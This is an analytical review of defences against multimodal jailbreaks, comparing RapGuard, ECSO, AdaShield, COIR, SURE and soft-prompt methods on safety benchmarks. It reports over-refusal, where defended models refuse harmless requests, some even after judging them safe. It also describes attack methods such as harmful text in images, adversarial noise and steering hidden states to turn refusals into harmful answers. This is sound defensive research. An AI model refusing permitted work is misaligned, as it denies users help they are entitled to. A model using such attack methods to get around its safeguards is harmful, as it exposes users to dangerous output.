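$$y_{\text{raw}} = F_\theta(x_i, x_t), \qquad s_{\text{eval}} = F_\theta\big(x_i, P_{\text{eval}}(x_t, y_{\text{raw}})\big)$$

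If the verdict $s_{\text{eval}}$ is that the draft is safe, the user gets the draft. Otherwise the model writes a safety rationale $\hat r$, the system builds a defensive prompt from it and places this before the user's text, and the model answers again:

$$\hat r = F_\theta\big(x_i, T(x_t)\big), \qquad x_t' = D(\hat r) \oplus x_t, \qquad y_{\text{final}} = F_\theta(x_i, x_t')$$

$P_{\text{eval}}$, $T$ and $D$ are templates, and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The paper does not give the wording of the templates, the value of the safety threshold for the verdict, or the "predefined safety rules" that, according to a caption, also go into the prompt. Anyone who builds the system has to supply all three.

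The example below shows how the child-and-wine request from Jiang and colleagues would go through the system. The rest of its wording is invented.

1. **Draft answer.** The model receives a picture of bottles of wine and the text "Teach a kid to buy this drink". It writes a cheerful lesson about finding the right shelf, counting out the money and paying at the till.
2. **Self-check.** The model receives the picture again, together with the request, the draft and a question about whether the draft is harmful. Suppose it answers yes.
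3. **Safety rationale.** The model receives the picture and the request inside a template that asks for an analysis of the risks. It writes that the bottles contain alcohol, that the buyer would be a child, and that shops may not sell alcohol to children.
4. **Defensive prompt.** The system inserts this analysis into another template, which adds an instruction not to help a child obtain alcohol, and puts the result before the original request.
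5. **Second answer.** The model reads the picture and the longer text. It declines, gives the reason, and suggests practising with a carton of juice.

Step 4 only joins pieces of text and needs no model call, so the system makes two calls if the draft passes the self-check and four if it is flagged. A flagged draft would need a fifth call if the model had to turn the rationale into a prompt. If the self-check flags a share $\varphi$ of drafts, the system averages $2 + 2\varphi$ calls per request. A service with almost no harmful traffic would therefore make about two calls per request, although the self-check can be a one-word answer, which takes less compute than a full reply.

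Most requests never get a rationale, because the model writes one only if its self-check flags the draft. In the wine example, the draft in step 1 is a harmless lesson about shelves and coins when read on its own. To flag it, the model has to connect the child in the text with the alcohol in the picture, which is the connection the rationale is supposed to supply. If the self-check misses that connection, the system returns the draft.

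In the equations, the rationale step takes neither the draft nor the verdict as input, so the model has to find the danger again from the image and request alone. Research on ECSO shows that this is harder than recognising the danger in a finished answer.

### ECSO, the source of the self-check

RapGuard's first two steps have the same form as those of ECSO, an earlier defence. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen et al., 2024) based ECSO on two observations. The first came from VLSafe, where the typed question is openly harmful and the picture is harmless. With the picture attached, four of five models gave harmless answers to only about 20% of requests. Without it, all five did so for close to 100%. The second was that models are much better at recognising a harmful answer than at avoiding writing one.

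ECSO has the model draft a response, then asks it whether the draft is "harmful, unsafe and unethical". If the answer is yes, the model describes the image, guided by the user's question so that the description includes the relevant details. It then answers the question from this description, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical. This takes two model calls if the draft passes and four if it fails. The main difference from RapGuard is that ECSO removes the image after a draft fails, while RapGuard keeps the image and adds a rationale.

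Gou, Chen and colleagues tested a variant of ECSO in which the model saw both the image and its description. On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a harmless rate of 20.5% with no defence, 85.6% with this variant, and 91.8% with ECSO. The variant is fairly close to RapGuard, because the model sees the image, a text it has just written about the image, and a safety instruction. The loss relative to ECSO was larger on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image. A rationale would have to make up for that loss to outperform ECSO.

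LLaVA-1.5-7B's self-check was more accurate when it judged its answers than when it judged only the requests. On 1,000 of its answers, half of them harmful, the model classified 95.0% correctly. It classified 75.6% correctly from the image and question alone, and 82.6% from the question and a description of the image. The gap was smaller for most of the other models. ShareGPT4V-7B, for example, scored 96.6% on answers and 90.2% on the image and question.

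ECSO depends on the language model's ability to refuse a request once it is in words. In the political lobbying scenario, LLaVA gave acceptable answers to only 4.6% of text-only questions, and its harmless rate on SD+OCR images fell from 6.5% to 5.2% with ECSO.

In one example from Gou, Chen and colleagues, an adversarial image with optimised pixel noise made MiniGPT-4 write hate speech instead of describing the image. ECSO's final answer, generated without the image, was still a refusal. RapGuard generates both its rationale and its second answer with the attacker's image as input, so a similar image could affect both.

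### Results on harmful requests

Jiang and colleagues measured harmless rates on MM-SafetyBench using GPT-4 and manual verification. These are the averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B over the nine scenarios in their table:

| Image type | Undefended | ECSO | AdaShield | RapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD | 85.3% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 98.1% |
| OCR | 51.4% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 98.0% |
| SD+OCR | 51.4% | 86.1% | 85.9% | 97.1% |

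On SD+OCR images, 48.6% of answers are harmful with no defence, 13.9% with ECSO and 2.9% with RapGuard. RapGuard's lead over ECSO is largest on pornography, where its harmless rate is 95.2% compared with 76.2%. The gap is small on economic harm, where the harmless rate is 86.9% with no defence, 96.7% with ECSO and 97.3% with RapGuard. Jiang and colleagues also report that RapGuard had the highest harmless rates on four other models: CogVLM, MiniGPT-v2, ShareGPT4V-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat.

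On VLSafe, they report an average improvement of 60% over the undefended models and better results than ECSO and AdaShield on all five models. The 60% must be in percentage points, because a relative rise of 60% from LLaVA's undefended rate of about 20% would give only about 32%, far below the 91.8% that ECSO achieved on the same model.

Neither test set addresses the two complaints that motivated the method. In MM-SafetyBench the harmful phrase or object is in the image, and in VLSafe the harm is in the text, so a model could do well on both without working out that two harmless inputs are dangerous together. The medication example belongs to MM-SafetyBench's health scenario, which Jiang and colleagues left out because text-only models also do poorly there. The evidence that rationales help in these cases consists of two worked examples, the wine request and a question about taking a herbal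 product. In the herbal example, the model suggests checking for warnings when given a static prompt. With RapGuard, it warns about interactions with medicines and advises consulting a healthcare provider.

### Results on ordinary questions

On MM-Vet, the test of ordinary visual questions, the scores were as follows.

| Model | Undefended | RapGuard | RapGuard without self-check | ECSO | AdaShield |
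|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 33.2 | 33.2 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| CogVLM | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 14.5 |

Without the self-check, every request gets a rationale and a defensive prompt, and the models lose between 10% and 19% of their scores. So the rationale is not enough for the model to reliably recognize harmless questions. With the self-check, the loss disappears because ordinary questions get neither a rationale nor a defensive prompt. AdaShield-A protects its MM-Vet score in much the same way.

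All 21 scores for RapGuard without the self-check (the three totals above and six sub-scores per model) are multiples of half a point. They may be rounded, so the size of the loss is approximate.

All 21 scores with the self-check equal the undefended scores. That would happen if the check flagged none of the questions and the researchers graded each answer only once. ECSO's check has the same form, so it should also leave the scores almost unchanged, but LLaVA's score rises by 2.4 points with ECSO. One question on MM-Vet is worth at most 0.46 points, so at least six answers must have received a different grade. Gou, Chen and colleagues found that ECSO's check flagged only one of the 218 questions and that the score moved from 30.5 to 30.6. The higher ECSO score in the newer table probably comes from variation between runs or in the grading. Variation of that size would also make a small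 loss from RapGuard hard to detect.

Jiang and colleagues do not say which version of AdaShield they used. MiniGPT-v2's score of 14.5 suggests they used AdaShield-A, since Wang and colleagues measured 13.9 with that version and 1.4 with AdaShield-S. If so, Jiang and colleagues' main comparison is with retrieved prompts, not the static prompts they criticise.

### What these figures require of the self-check

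Together, the safety and MM-Vet results imply a very accurate self-check. Let $h$ be the share of harmful requests that get a harmful draft, $m$ the share of those drafts that the check misses, and $q$ the share of flagged harmful drafts for which the second answer is harmful as well. The final rate of harmful answers is then at least

$$h\,\big[m + (1-m)\,q\big]$$

It could be slightly higher, because the check may also flag a harmless draft and get a harmful second answer in return. On SD+OCR images, $h$ should be about 48.6%, the undefended rate, and the final rate is 2.9%. Even if every second answer is harmless ($q = 0$),

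$$m \le \frac{0.029}{0.486} \approx 0.06$$

The self-check must therefore catch at least 94% of harmful drafts. If 3% of the second answers are harmful, it can miss only about 3% of those drafts. Some scenarios require an even lower miss rate. For illegal activity with OCR images, harmful answers fall from 77.3% to 1.5%, so the check can miss at most 1.9% of the harmful drafts.

The MM-Vet results limit how common false alarms could be. LLaVA loses 4.2 points when every question gets the rationale treatment. If the wrongly flagged questions were typical, flagging more than about 2.4% of the questions (five of the 218) would lead to an expected drop of at least 0.1 points.

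The ECSO experiments suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model might come close to doing both when the harm is obvious. LLaVA-1.5-7B judged 1,000 answers with 95.0% accuracy, which means it made 50 mistakes. It raised false alarms on 0.46% of MM-Vet questions and 1.23% of questions in MMBench, a multiple-choice test. The 500 safe answers in the experiment were replies to ordinary questions from LLaVA's own training data. If the false-alarm rate on them was also around 1%, the model missed about 45 of the 500 harmful answers, or 9%. That is not far above the 6% limit, and a better-worded check might close the gap.

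The harmful half of that experiment came from VLSafe and three MM-SafetyBench scenarios: illegal activity, hate speech and physical harm. Other scenarios seem harder. On pornography with SD+OCR images, 30.3% of LLaVA's answers were harmful without a defense and 23.8% with ECSO. Either ECSO's check missed many of the harmful drafts or the second answers were often harmful too. With RapGuard the rate was 4.8%, so its check missed at most 16% of the harmful drafts.

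Independent tests of ECSO are less encouraging. Gou, Dong and colleagues found that it reduced ASR on LLaVA-1.5-7B only from 62.72% to 44.69% on FigStep-style images and from 51.55% to 19.44% on MM-SafetyBench. On GLM-4V-9B, a newer and slightly larger model, ASR on the FigStep-style images fell from 55.56% to 51.98%, and six of seven scores on ordinary tasks did not change. One would expect these results from a self-check that almost never flags anything. Unchanged scores on ordinary tasks are therefore weak evidence that a self-check works, because a check that passes every draft would also produce them.

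If the self-check is accurate enough to explain RapGuard's results, the rationale would add little on these benchmarks. A simpler system could run the same check and give a fixed refusal whenever it flagged a draft. Its harmless rate would be at least as high as RapGuard's, because no flagged draft could lead to a harmful answer. It would never make more than two calls, and its MM-Vet score would match the undefended model's as long as the check flagged almost no ordinary questions.

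A rationale can improve the answer after a flag, either by giving a more useful explanation or by letting the model answer a harmless request that the check flagged by mistake. Gou, Chen and colleagues measured the second benefit for ECSO by comparing its full procedure with a fixed refusal. On MM-Vet, the full procedure scored 30.6 and the fixed refusal scored 30.0. The difference is small because the check rarely flagged those questions. It could be much larger on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which Jiang and colleagues did not test.

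### How far to trust the table

The most useful test of the rationale would keep the self-check and replace the generated prompt with a static one. Jiang and colleagues describe this comparison and state that RapGuard did better than the static prompt on all three image types. But the table of results is blank in the HTML version of the paper, perhaps because of a conversion fault, and the text gives only RapGuard's averages. There is therefore no published figure for how much the rationale itself contributes.

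The main results also contain irregularities. In the eight scenarios listed in the paper's text, all 48 undefended and ECSO figures are identical to those in the ECSO paper. Reusing a baseline is normal, but the comparison is fair only if the scoring was the same. For the ninth scenario in the table, political lobbying, Jiang and colleagues report a harmless rate of 72.5% for undefended LLaVA on SD+OCR images, compared with 6.5% in the ECSO paper and 3.3% implied by the ASR that Liu and colleagues reported. A different rule for what counts as harmful could explain the gap, since the original rule counts any political opinion as unsafe. Leaving this scenario out barely affects the ranking. The average harmless rates over the other eight are 48.8% undefended, about 86.4% for both ECSO and AdaShield, and about 97.1% for RapGuard.

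The AdaShield column is harder to explain. In all 27 combinations of scenario and image type, AdaShield's harmless rate is within 0.4 points of ECSO's. The two methods work in quite different ways, and Gou, Dong and colleagues found them far apart on the same model, with ASRs of 1.13% for AdaShield-S and 19.44% for ECSO on their sample of MM-SafetyBench. (The printed OCR averages for both methods are also about a point lower than the mean of their nine scenarios, which flatters RapGuard very slightly.)

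Another check is whether the reported rates are possible given the number of questions in each scenario. MM-SafetyBench has 44 questions on malware, so one run over all of them can give a harmless rate of 97.7% (43 of 44) or 100%, with nothing in between. RapGuard's malware rates are 98.9%, 98.2% and 97.8%. Over all nine scenarios, only three of RapGuard's 27 rates and two of AdaShield's can correspond to a whole number of harmless answers out of the full set. All 48 figures that match the ECSO paper can correspond to a whole number, to within a tenth of a point.

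Testing on fewer questions would not explain this, because the possible values would be even further apart. Averaging over repeated runs, or over several judgements of each answer, would produce intermediate values, but the description of the experiments mentions neither. How the figures were produced cannot be determined from the mismatch alone. Anyone relying on differences of a few points would need the number of runs and the individual judgements.

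Jiang and colleagues also did not test RapGuard against FigStep, perturbation-based attacks, or attackers who adjust their requests to get past it, and they leave more diverse attacks to future work. Their results support only the claim that an extra self-check followed by a second, guarded attempt can block most ready-made attacks like those in MM-SafetyBench. ECSO had already shown much the same. How much the rationale adds to this protection is unknown.

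### COIR: inferring what the user wants

In *COIR*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Choi, Jang and Kim try to get a similar benefit from a single prompt. It instructs the model to infer the true intention behind the input and use it when answering. This defensive prompt is static, but it makes the model produce an analysis specific to each request. It avoids the extra calls of ECSO and RapGuard, which Choi and colleagues consider impractical.

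They first tested whether a model can recognise a jailbreak from the input alone, for instance by showing it a harmful image with a harmless question and asking for a yes or no. They report that step-by-step reasoning makes models better at this, adding a rationale helps further, and inferring a malicious intention works better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This gives some support to the idea that writing about a request helps a model judge it. It also addresses the weak point in ECSO's comparison, where LLaVA was much worse at judging inputs than answers.

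Choi and colleagues report an average defence success rate of 84.22% (an ASR of about 16%) for COIR on HADES, a set of attacks that combines harmful images with optimised noise. The RapGuard tests left out this type of attack. Gou, Dong and colleagues measured an ASR of 53.87% on HADES for LLaVA-1.5-7B without a defence, though they used their own selection of attacks and their own scoring. In their abstract, Choi and colleagues claim that COIR's utility on ordinary questions is comparable to that of existing defences, which is a weaker claim than no loss compared with the undefended model.

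Looking for intentions helps a model tell a worrying phrase from a worrying purpose, as when a user asks how to kill a Python process. It may be less suited to requests that are dangerous without any bad intent. For example, a parent who wants a child to fetch a bottle of wine may mean no harm, and a model that looks for malice could reasonably find none.

### SURE: training the reasoning into the model

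Gou, Dong and colleagues also started with a safety-reasoning prompt, and their results are the closest independent test of making a model write a safety analysis before every answer. The prompt tells the model to examine the image and text for open and hidden intentions, work out what the user wants, and assess the risk before it replies. The model gives its reasoning and answer in one response, with no self-check to exempt harmless requests.

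The 900 attacks came from SafeBench, MM-SafetyBench and HADES. The harmless requests were safe image-and-text pairs from VLGuard and 250 XSTest questions printed as images. The XSTest questions are safe but contain alarming words.

| Model | ASR, no prompt | ASR, with prompt | Over-refusal, no prompt | Over-refusal, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 43.44% | 4.78% | 5.07% | 24.50% |
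| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 48.33% | 15.33% | 1.73% | 8.29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.33% | 5.89% | 1.61% | 20.79% |

The prompt blocked most attacks on all three models, but it raised LLaVA's refusal rate on harmless requests from about one in 60 to one in five, and to 52% on part of the harmless set. In some of these refusals, LLaVA correctly concluded that the request carried no malicious risk and then wrote "sorry" anyway. So a correct rationale does not guarantee a correct answer, at least in a model of this size. RapGuard without its self-check may have the same problem. It lost 4.2 points on MM-Vet with LLaVA, and because MM-Vet contains few questions that sound risky, the loss on requests like those in XSTest could be much larger.

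Gou, Dong and colleagues concluded that models need training to reason about safety, and developed a training method called SURE. They wrote or collected 538 harmful instructions and printed them on blank images. They added 50 harmless questions from XSTest and 570 general visual questions. GPT-4o then wrote a structured analysis and answer for each. For a harmful request, the analysis describes the image, identifies the user's intention and names the rule the request breaks. For an XSTest question, it explains why the question sounds harmful but is not, and compares it with a harmful request of the same form.

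The fine-tuning uses every example twice, once with the analysis and once with only the answer, so that the model can also reply without lengthy reasoning. The analyses seem to matter, because DeepSeek-VL trained on answers alone resisted simple attacks better than the original model but resisted more complex ones worse.

The rows give ASR for LLaVA-1.5-7B, except the last, which shows how many of 200 harmless XSTest questions the model answered. The paper's caption labels the XSTest figures as refusals, but that would mean the undefended model refused every question, so they must count answers.

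| Test | No defence | AdaShield-S | ECSO | SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep-style | 62.72% | 5.68% | 44.69% | 0.00% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 51.55% | 1.13% | 19.44% | 3.10% |
| HADES | 53.87% | 0.13% | 13.73% | 4.93% |
| HIMRD | 62.29% | 52.57% | 33.71% | 5.43% |
| XSTest answered | 200 | 151 | 200 | 198 |

SURE is the only one of the three defences that does well on every test. Its MM-Vet score was 32.48, compared with 33.30 for the original model. The tests favour it somewhat, because the training set includes 45 rewritten SafeBench instructions printed on blank images, and the 50 XSTest questions in training come from the same collection as the 200 in the test. The training set included nothing from VLGuard, and the gains on that test were smaller. LLaVA's refusal rate rose from 6.79% to 58.82% for requests with an unsafe image, and from 0.18% to 5.02% for harmless requests.

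Another test, SIUO, pairs images and texts that are safe apart but unsafe together, like the child and the wine. DeepSeek-VL's score rose from 23.95 to 32.34 out of 100 after training. The other two models hardly changed: LLaVA went from 30.54 to 31.14 and GLM-4V from 35.33 to 35.93. Training on more than a thousand written analyses had taught these two models to refuse harmful phrases in images, but almost nothing about this kind of request.

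## What the added text changes in the model's behaviour

Unlike SURE, a defensive prompt leaves the model's weights alone. It can still change the answer, because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes the probability of each token from everything that precedes it. For an image $x_i$, a defensive prompt $s$, the user's text $x_t$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens,

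$$P(y \mid x_i, s, x_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(y_k \mid x_i, s, x_t, y_{<k})$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer already written. The weights determine how the model computes these probabilities, and the prompt is one of the inputs. A small change at the start can decide the rest. Suppose a model would open with "Sure" with probability 0.55 and with "Sorry" with probability 0.45, and a defensive prompt reverses the two figures. If the model always takes the likeliest token, a full set of instructions becomes a refusal. This may be why the refusal wording mattered so much in AdaShield's prompt.

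A change from an answer to a refusal doesn't show whether the prompt helped the model identify the harm or just made it more likely to refuse any request.

### A general shift and better discrimination

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two effects. A safety shift raises the probability of refusal for both harmful and harmless requests. Harmfulness discrimination widens the gap between them by raising the probability for harmful requests, lowering it for harmless ones, or both. The refusal probabilities below are invented to show the difference.

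| Request | No prompt | After a general shift | After better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I forge a parking permit?" | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "How do I forge a horseshoe?" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "What breed is this dog?" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

If the model refuses whenever the probability is at least 0.5, it answers all three questions when it has no defensive prompt. After the shift it refuses both forging questions, and after better discrimination it refuses only the one about the permit. A smaller shift of 0.10 would also have given the right decisions, because the model already gave the permit question a higher probability than the horseshoe question. If that order had been reversed, no shift would have worked.

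To measure the effects, Long and colleagues compared refusal probabilities with a defence, $p_s$, and without one, $p_0$. For a group of requests $G$ (harmful or harmless), the mean shift is

$$\Delta_G = \mathbb{E}_{x \in G}[p_s(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in G}[p_0(x)]$$

and the change in distance between the groups is

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \mathrm{Dist}(P^{s}_{\text{harmless}}, P^{s}_{\text{harmful}}) - \mathrm{Dist}(P^{0}_{\text{harmless}}, P^{0}_{\text{harmful}})$$

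where $P$ is the distribution of refusal probabilities within a group and Dist is a measure of how little two distributions overlap, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A prompt that moved all requests up the scale together would give two positive mean shifts and no change in distance.

The probabilities come from showing LLaVA-1.5-13B a request and asking it to choose 0 or 1, where one digit means "comply" and the other "refuse". The question was asked twice, with the digits swapped the second time, and the results were averaged in case the model favoured one digit.

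### Which defences produce which effect

The study covers 28 defences, alone and in combination. Three are static defensive prompts, which Long and colleagues call system reminders. One is AdaShield-S's wording with an extra opening sentence, another is a safety policy that lists what the model may and may not discuss in nine areas, and the third is a set of six example exchanges, half of them refusals. Other defences retrain the model or change how it selects tokens. In "query refactoring", the model writes a caption for the image or a statement of the user's intention, and the system adds this text to the question as a hint. Some defences add random noise to the image or text.

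In the 0-or-1 test, the static prompts and the retraining methods mainly produced a general shift. Captions and stated intentions mainly improved discrimination, and noise had little effect. Long and colleagues found the same pattern on LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and a text-only Llama model.

This test may not reflect how a model behaves when it writes an answer, though. Long and colleagues note that they have not validated it as a measure of the model's real tendency to refuse. Models refused more often when choosing a digit than when writing an answer, and the defences widened this gap. Across defences, the rank correlation between the two settings was only 0.59.

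Two LLaVA-1.5 models also answered the requests in full. The MM-SafetyBench sample had 634 harmful requests with SD+OCR images and 450 harmless requests from another source. The MOSSBench sample had 240 harmless requests that look alarming and, for contrast, 196 clearly harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of each group that the models refused, according to keyword scoring.

| Added text | 7B, MM-SafetyBench: harmful / harmless | 7B, MOSSBench: harmful / harmless | 13B, MOSSBench: harmful / harmless |
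|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 2 | 14 / 3 | 30 / 4 |
| AdaShield-S wording | 12 / 4 | 32 / 4 | 47 / 8 |
| Safety policy | 8 / 4 | 18 / 2 | 34 / 3 |
| Six examples | 15 / 3 | 37 / 5 | 52 / 8 |
| Caption | 9 / 2 | 21 / 2 | 27 / 6 |
| Stated intention | 7 / 2 | 20 / 1 | 26 / 3 |
| Caption and AdaShield-S wording | 34 / 4 | 53 / 21 | 50 / 18 |
| Stated intention and AdaShield-S wording | 36 / 3 | 51 / 14 | 49 / 10 |

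These results fit the two labels only loosely. On the 7B model, AdaShield-S's wording raised refusals of harmful MOSSBench requests by 18 points and of harmless ones by 1, which hardly looks like a general shift. Refusal rates alone can't show whether it is one, because a general shift could produce the same result if most of the harmless requests started too far below the refusal threshold to cross it.

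The evidence that captions and stated intentions help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones is weak. The stated intention helped the 7B model on both halves of MOSSBench, but it made the 13B model refuse fewer requests of both kinds, which is a shift towards compliance. The caption made the 13B model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Each of these changes on the 13B model involves fewer than ten requests and may be noise, but none of them supports the claim that the added text improved discrimination.

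All the static prompts were also weak in absolute terms. AdaShield-S's wording raised the 13B model's refusals on MM-SafetyBench only from 10% to 18%, far less than one would expect from Wang and colleagues' results. However, Long and colleagues put the wording in the system prompt rather than before the user's text, and they used different samples.

### Combining an analysis with an instruction

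Stating the intention had a larger effect when combined with AdaShield-S's wording than on its own. On the 7B model, the intention alone raised refusals of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests by 1 point and the wording alone raised them by 6. Using both raised refusals of harmful requests by 30 points and refusals of harmless requests by only 1. The effect was smaller on the 13B model, where refusals of harmful requests rose from 10% to 11% with the intention, 18% with the wording and 27% with both.

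A likely explanation is that the two texts add different things. A model asked for the user's intention may write out the harmful phrase from the picture as text. The static prompt supplies the instruction to refuse that this hint lacks, but on its own it leaves the harm in the picture. RapGuard also combines an analysis with an instruction, so this result is some of the best available evidence that its general approach makes sense.

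A plain caption worked about as well as a stated intention. With AdaShield-S's wording, the 7B model refused 34% of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests with a caption and 36% with an intention. The 13B model refused 33% with a caption and 27% with an intention. Most of the gain may therefore come from putting the picture into words rather than from reasoning about what the user wants.

Models refused fewer harmless requests when the combination included an intention instead of a caption. On MOSSBench, the refusal rate was 14% with an intention and 21% with a caption for the 7B model, and 10% and 18% for the 13B model. Refusals of harmful requests were nearly equal. Knowing what the user wants may help a model see that an alarming picture is innocent, but the two hints also differ in length and form, which could explain the gap.

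Adding the intention to the static prompt raised the 7B model's refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests from 4% to 14%. On the 13B model, it improved performance on harmful requests by 2 points and worsened it on harmless ones by 2. Long and colleagues describe such combinations as a balanced trade-off, which is fair for MM-SafetyBench but too favourable for MOSSBench.

Combining two defences that each cause a shift blocked more harmful requests but also led to more refusals of harmless ones. The six examples together with safety fine-tuning made the 7B model refuse 60% of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests and 23% of harmless MOSSBench ones. Replacing the image with a caption had the most extreme effect. With this change and AdaShield-S's wording, the 7B model refused 96% of the harmful requests in the MM-SafetyBench sample and 75% of the harmless requests. Its MM-Vet score fell only from 29.1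 to 24.4, so that test can miss a large amount of over-refusal.

### What safety prompts do inside the model

Before the work on multimodal models, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about text-only models in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. Models may need a safety prompt to help them tell harmful questions from harmless ones, or they may already be able to tell, in which case the prompt only makes them more likely to refuse.

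Zheng and colleagues generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in matched pairs, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They gave these to eight models of about 7 billion parameters, without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. They examined the hidden state at the last input token, the vector from which the model computes the first word of its answer. They plotted these states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

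The states for harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably increase the separation. All three prompts moved the states in similar directions, partly along what the researchers call the refusal direction, in which the models refuse more often. Harmless questions also moved that way. The next table shows the result for four of the models with the safety prompt published for Llama 2.

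| Model | Harmful questions answered: without → with prompt | Harmless questions refused: without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0% → 0% | 4% → 21% |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 21% → 5% | 1% → 8% |
| Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 | 65% → 20% | 0% → 5% |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 58% → 3% | 0% → 1% |

Llama-2-chat already refused every harmful question, so the prompt could only make its behaviour worse. OpenChat improved a great deal with almost no drawbacks. The same text can therefore help or hurt, depending on how close the model already is to refusing.

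Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, because they altered the hidden states instead of only plotting them. They added a question to the end of harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. When they pushed the hidden state along a direction associated with harmful content, the models tended to answer "Yes". When they pushed it along the refusal direction, the models still answered "No". A model can therefore become more likely to refuse without changing its assessment of the request. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact.

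Researchers disagree about whether this holds when the request includes an image. The ShiftDC paper concluded that images make models misclassify harmful requests as safe. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that the requests behind this conclusion had harmful words removed from their text, so the rewording could explain the result. They kept the text openly harmful and added images. In the middle and later layers of three multimodal models, a simple classifier could distinguish harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests almost perfectly. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality.

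In LLaVA-1.5-7B, pushing the states of refused requests along the direction from refused to answered ones turned 67.7% to 80.1% of the refusals into harmful answers. This is good evidence that the model often detects harm but fails to refuse. The evidence is strongest for openly harmful text, where a classifier could perhaps separate the groups by the words alone. It is much weaker for cases such as a child and a bottle of wine, where the model may never connect the two. A shift towards refusal should be enough for openly harmful text, but in cases like the wine example the model also needs to identify the risk.

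### Soft prompts

Zheng and colleagues used their findings to train a soft prompt. A model normally converts each token of text into a vector from a fixed table, but a soft prompt consists of vectors supplied directly to the model. Training adjusts these vectors while the model's weights stay frozen, so they need not correspond to any words. An operator can type a written prompt into any model, but training and using a soft prompt requires access to the model's internals. A soft prompt made for one model also won't generally work on another.

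Their method, DRO, starts from a written safety prompt. Let $f_r$ be the estimated log-odds of refusal, $h_0$ the hidden state with the written prompt and $h_\theta$ the state with the soft one. For a question with label $l$ (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), the main part of the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,l\,\log \sigma(d) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad d = f_r(h_\theta) - f_r(h_0)$$

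where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when harmful questions move towards refusal and harmless ones move away from it. Averaged over the eight models, compliance with harmful requests on MaliciousInstruct, a text benchmark, fell from 9.8% with the written prompt to 1.6% with the soft one. Refusals of new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. So a prompt can improve discrimination, even if written ones mostly cause a shift.

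An extra loss term trained the prompt to keep harmful and harmless questions distinguishable. Compliance was 7.8% with this term but without $\mathcal{L}_r$, little better than with the written prompt, and 1.8% with $\mathcal{L}_r$ but without the extra term. These models evidently did not need help telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

The words nearest to the trained vectors also matched the original text in 18 of 24 soft prompts and differed only slightly in the other six. Changes too small to alter the readable wording still had a large effect on behaviour, so it is risky to explain why a prompt works just by reading it.

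### Safety awareness that arrives late

Soft prompts can also go inside the answer. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyReminder*, noticed that multimodal models often give harmful instructions and then end with a warning that the activity is illegal. Such warning language clustered at the start and end of answers and was rare in between. The hidden states for harmful and harmless requests were also distinguishable when the model began its answer and harder to tell apart partway through, but they separated again after the researchers inserted a soft prompt.

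They call this delayed safety awareness, and trained a soft prompt of four vectors to bring that awareness back sooner. Each training input consists of an image, a request, the beginning of an answer and the soft prompt. The model learns to refuse after a harmful beginning and to continue as it would without the soft prompt after a harmless one. In use, the system pauses every 16 tokens, temporarily adds the soft prompt and runs a small classifier on the resulting hidden state. If the score exceeds 0.8, the soft prompt stays in and steers the model towards refusal. Otherwise, the system removes it and the answer continues.

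The defence reduced the average attack success rate across three sets of harmful requests and three optimised attacks from 76.1% to 5.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2-VL-7B. On LLaVA, the rate was 60.8% with the written self-reminder and 62.0% with DRO's soft prompt. LLaVA's MM-Vet score was 28.0 with the defence and 27.9 without it, and its refusals on that test rose from 2.3% to 3.7%.

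The training has two parts, one for the classifier's verdict and one for the wording of the reply. On four of the attack sets, the attack success rate for LLaVA was 78.4% with no defence and 6.2% with both parts. Training on the verdict alone gave 74.7%, and training on the reply alone gave 19.7%. Making the hidden state look "aware" therefore did little to stop attacks unless the model also learned to refuse. Tang and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt may have learned only to satisfy the classifier.

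Unlike the written reminders, the one inserted in the middle of an answer was learned, trained on partial answers and controlled by a classifier, so its timing may not be why it worked better. A fair test of timing would insert an ordinary written reminder at the same points, but Tang and colleagues do not report one.

RapGuard's self-check already makes some use of late awareness, because the model judges a finished draft. The rationale comes before the second answer, at a stage where the model's states were already fairly easy to tell apart in Tang and colleagues' plots.

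### Does the content of a rationale matter?

A rationale could put the harmful content of a picture into words, as a caption does. It could also connect two things that are harmful only in combination, whereas a static prompt can only instruct the model to make that connection. For a harmless request, it could explain why the alarming part is innocent. But its effect could also come from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", which might make the model refuse regardless of the request. A static prompt could produce that general shift towards refusal without the extra call.

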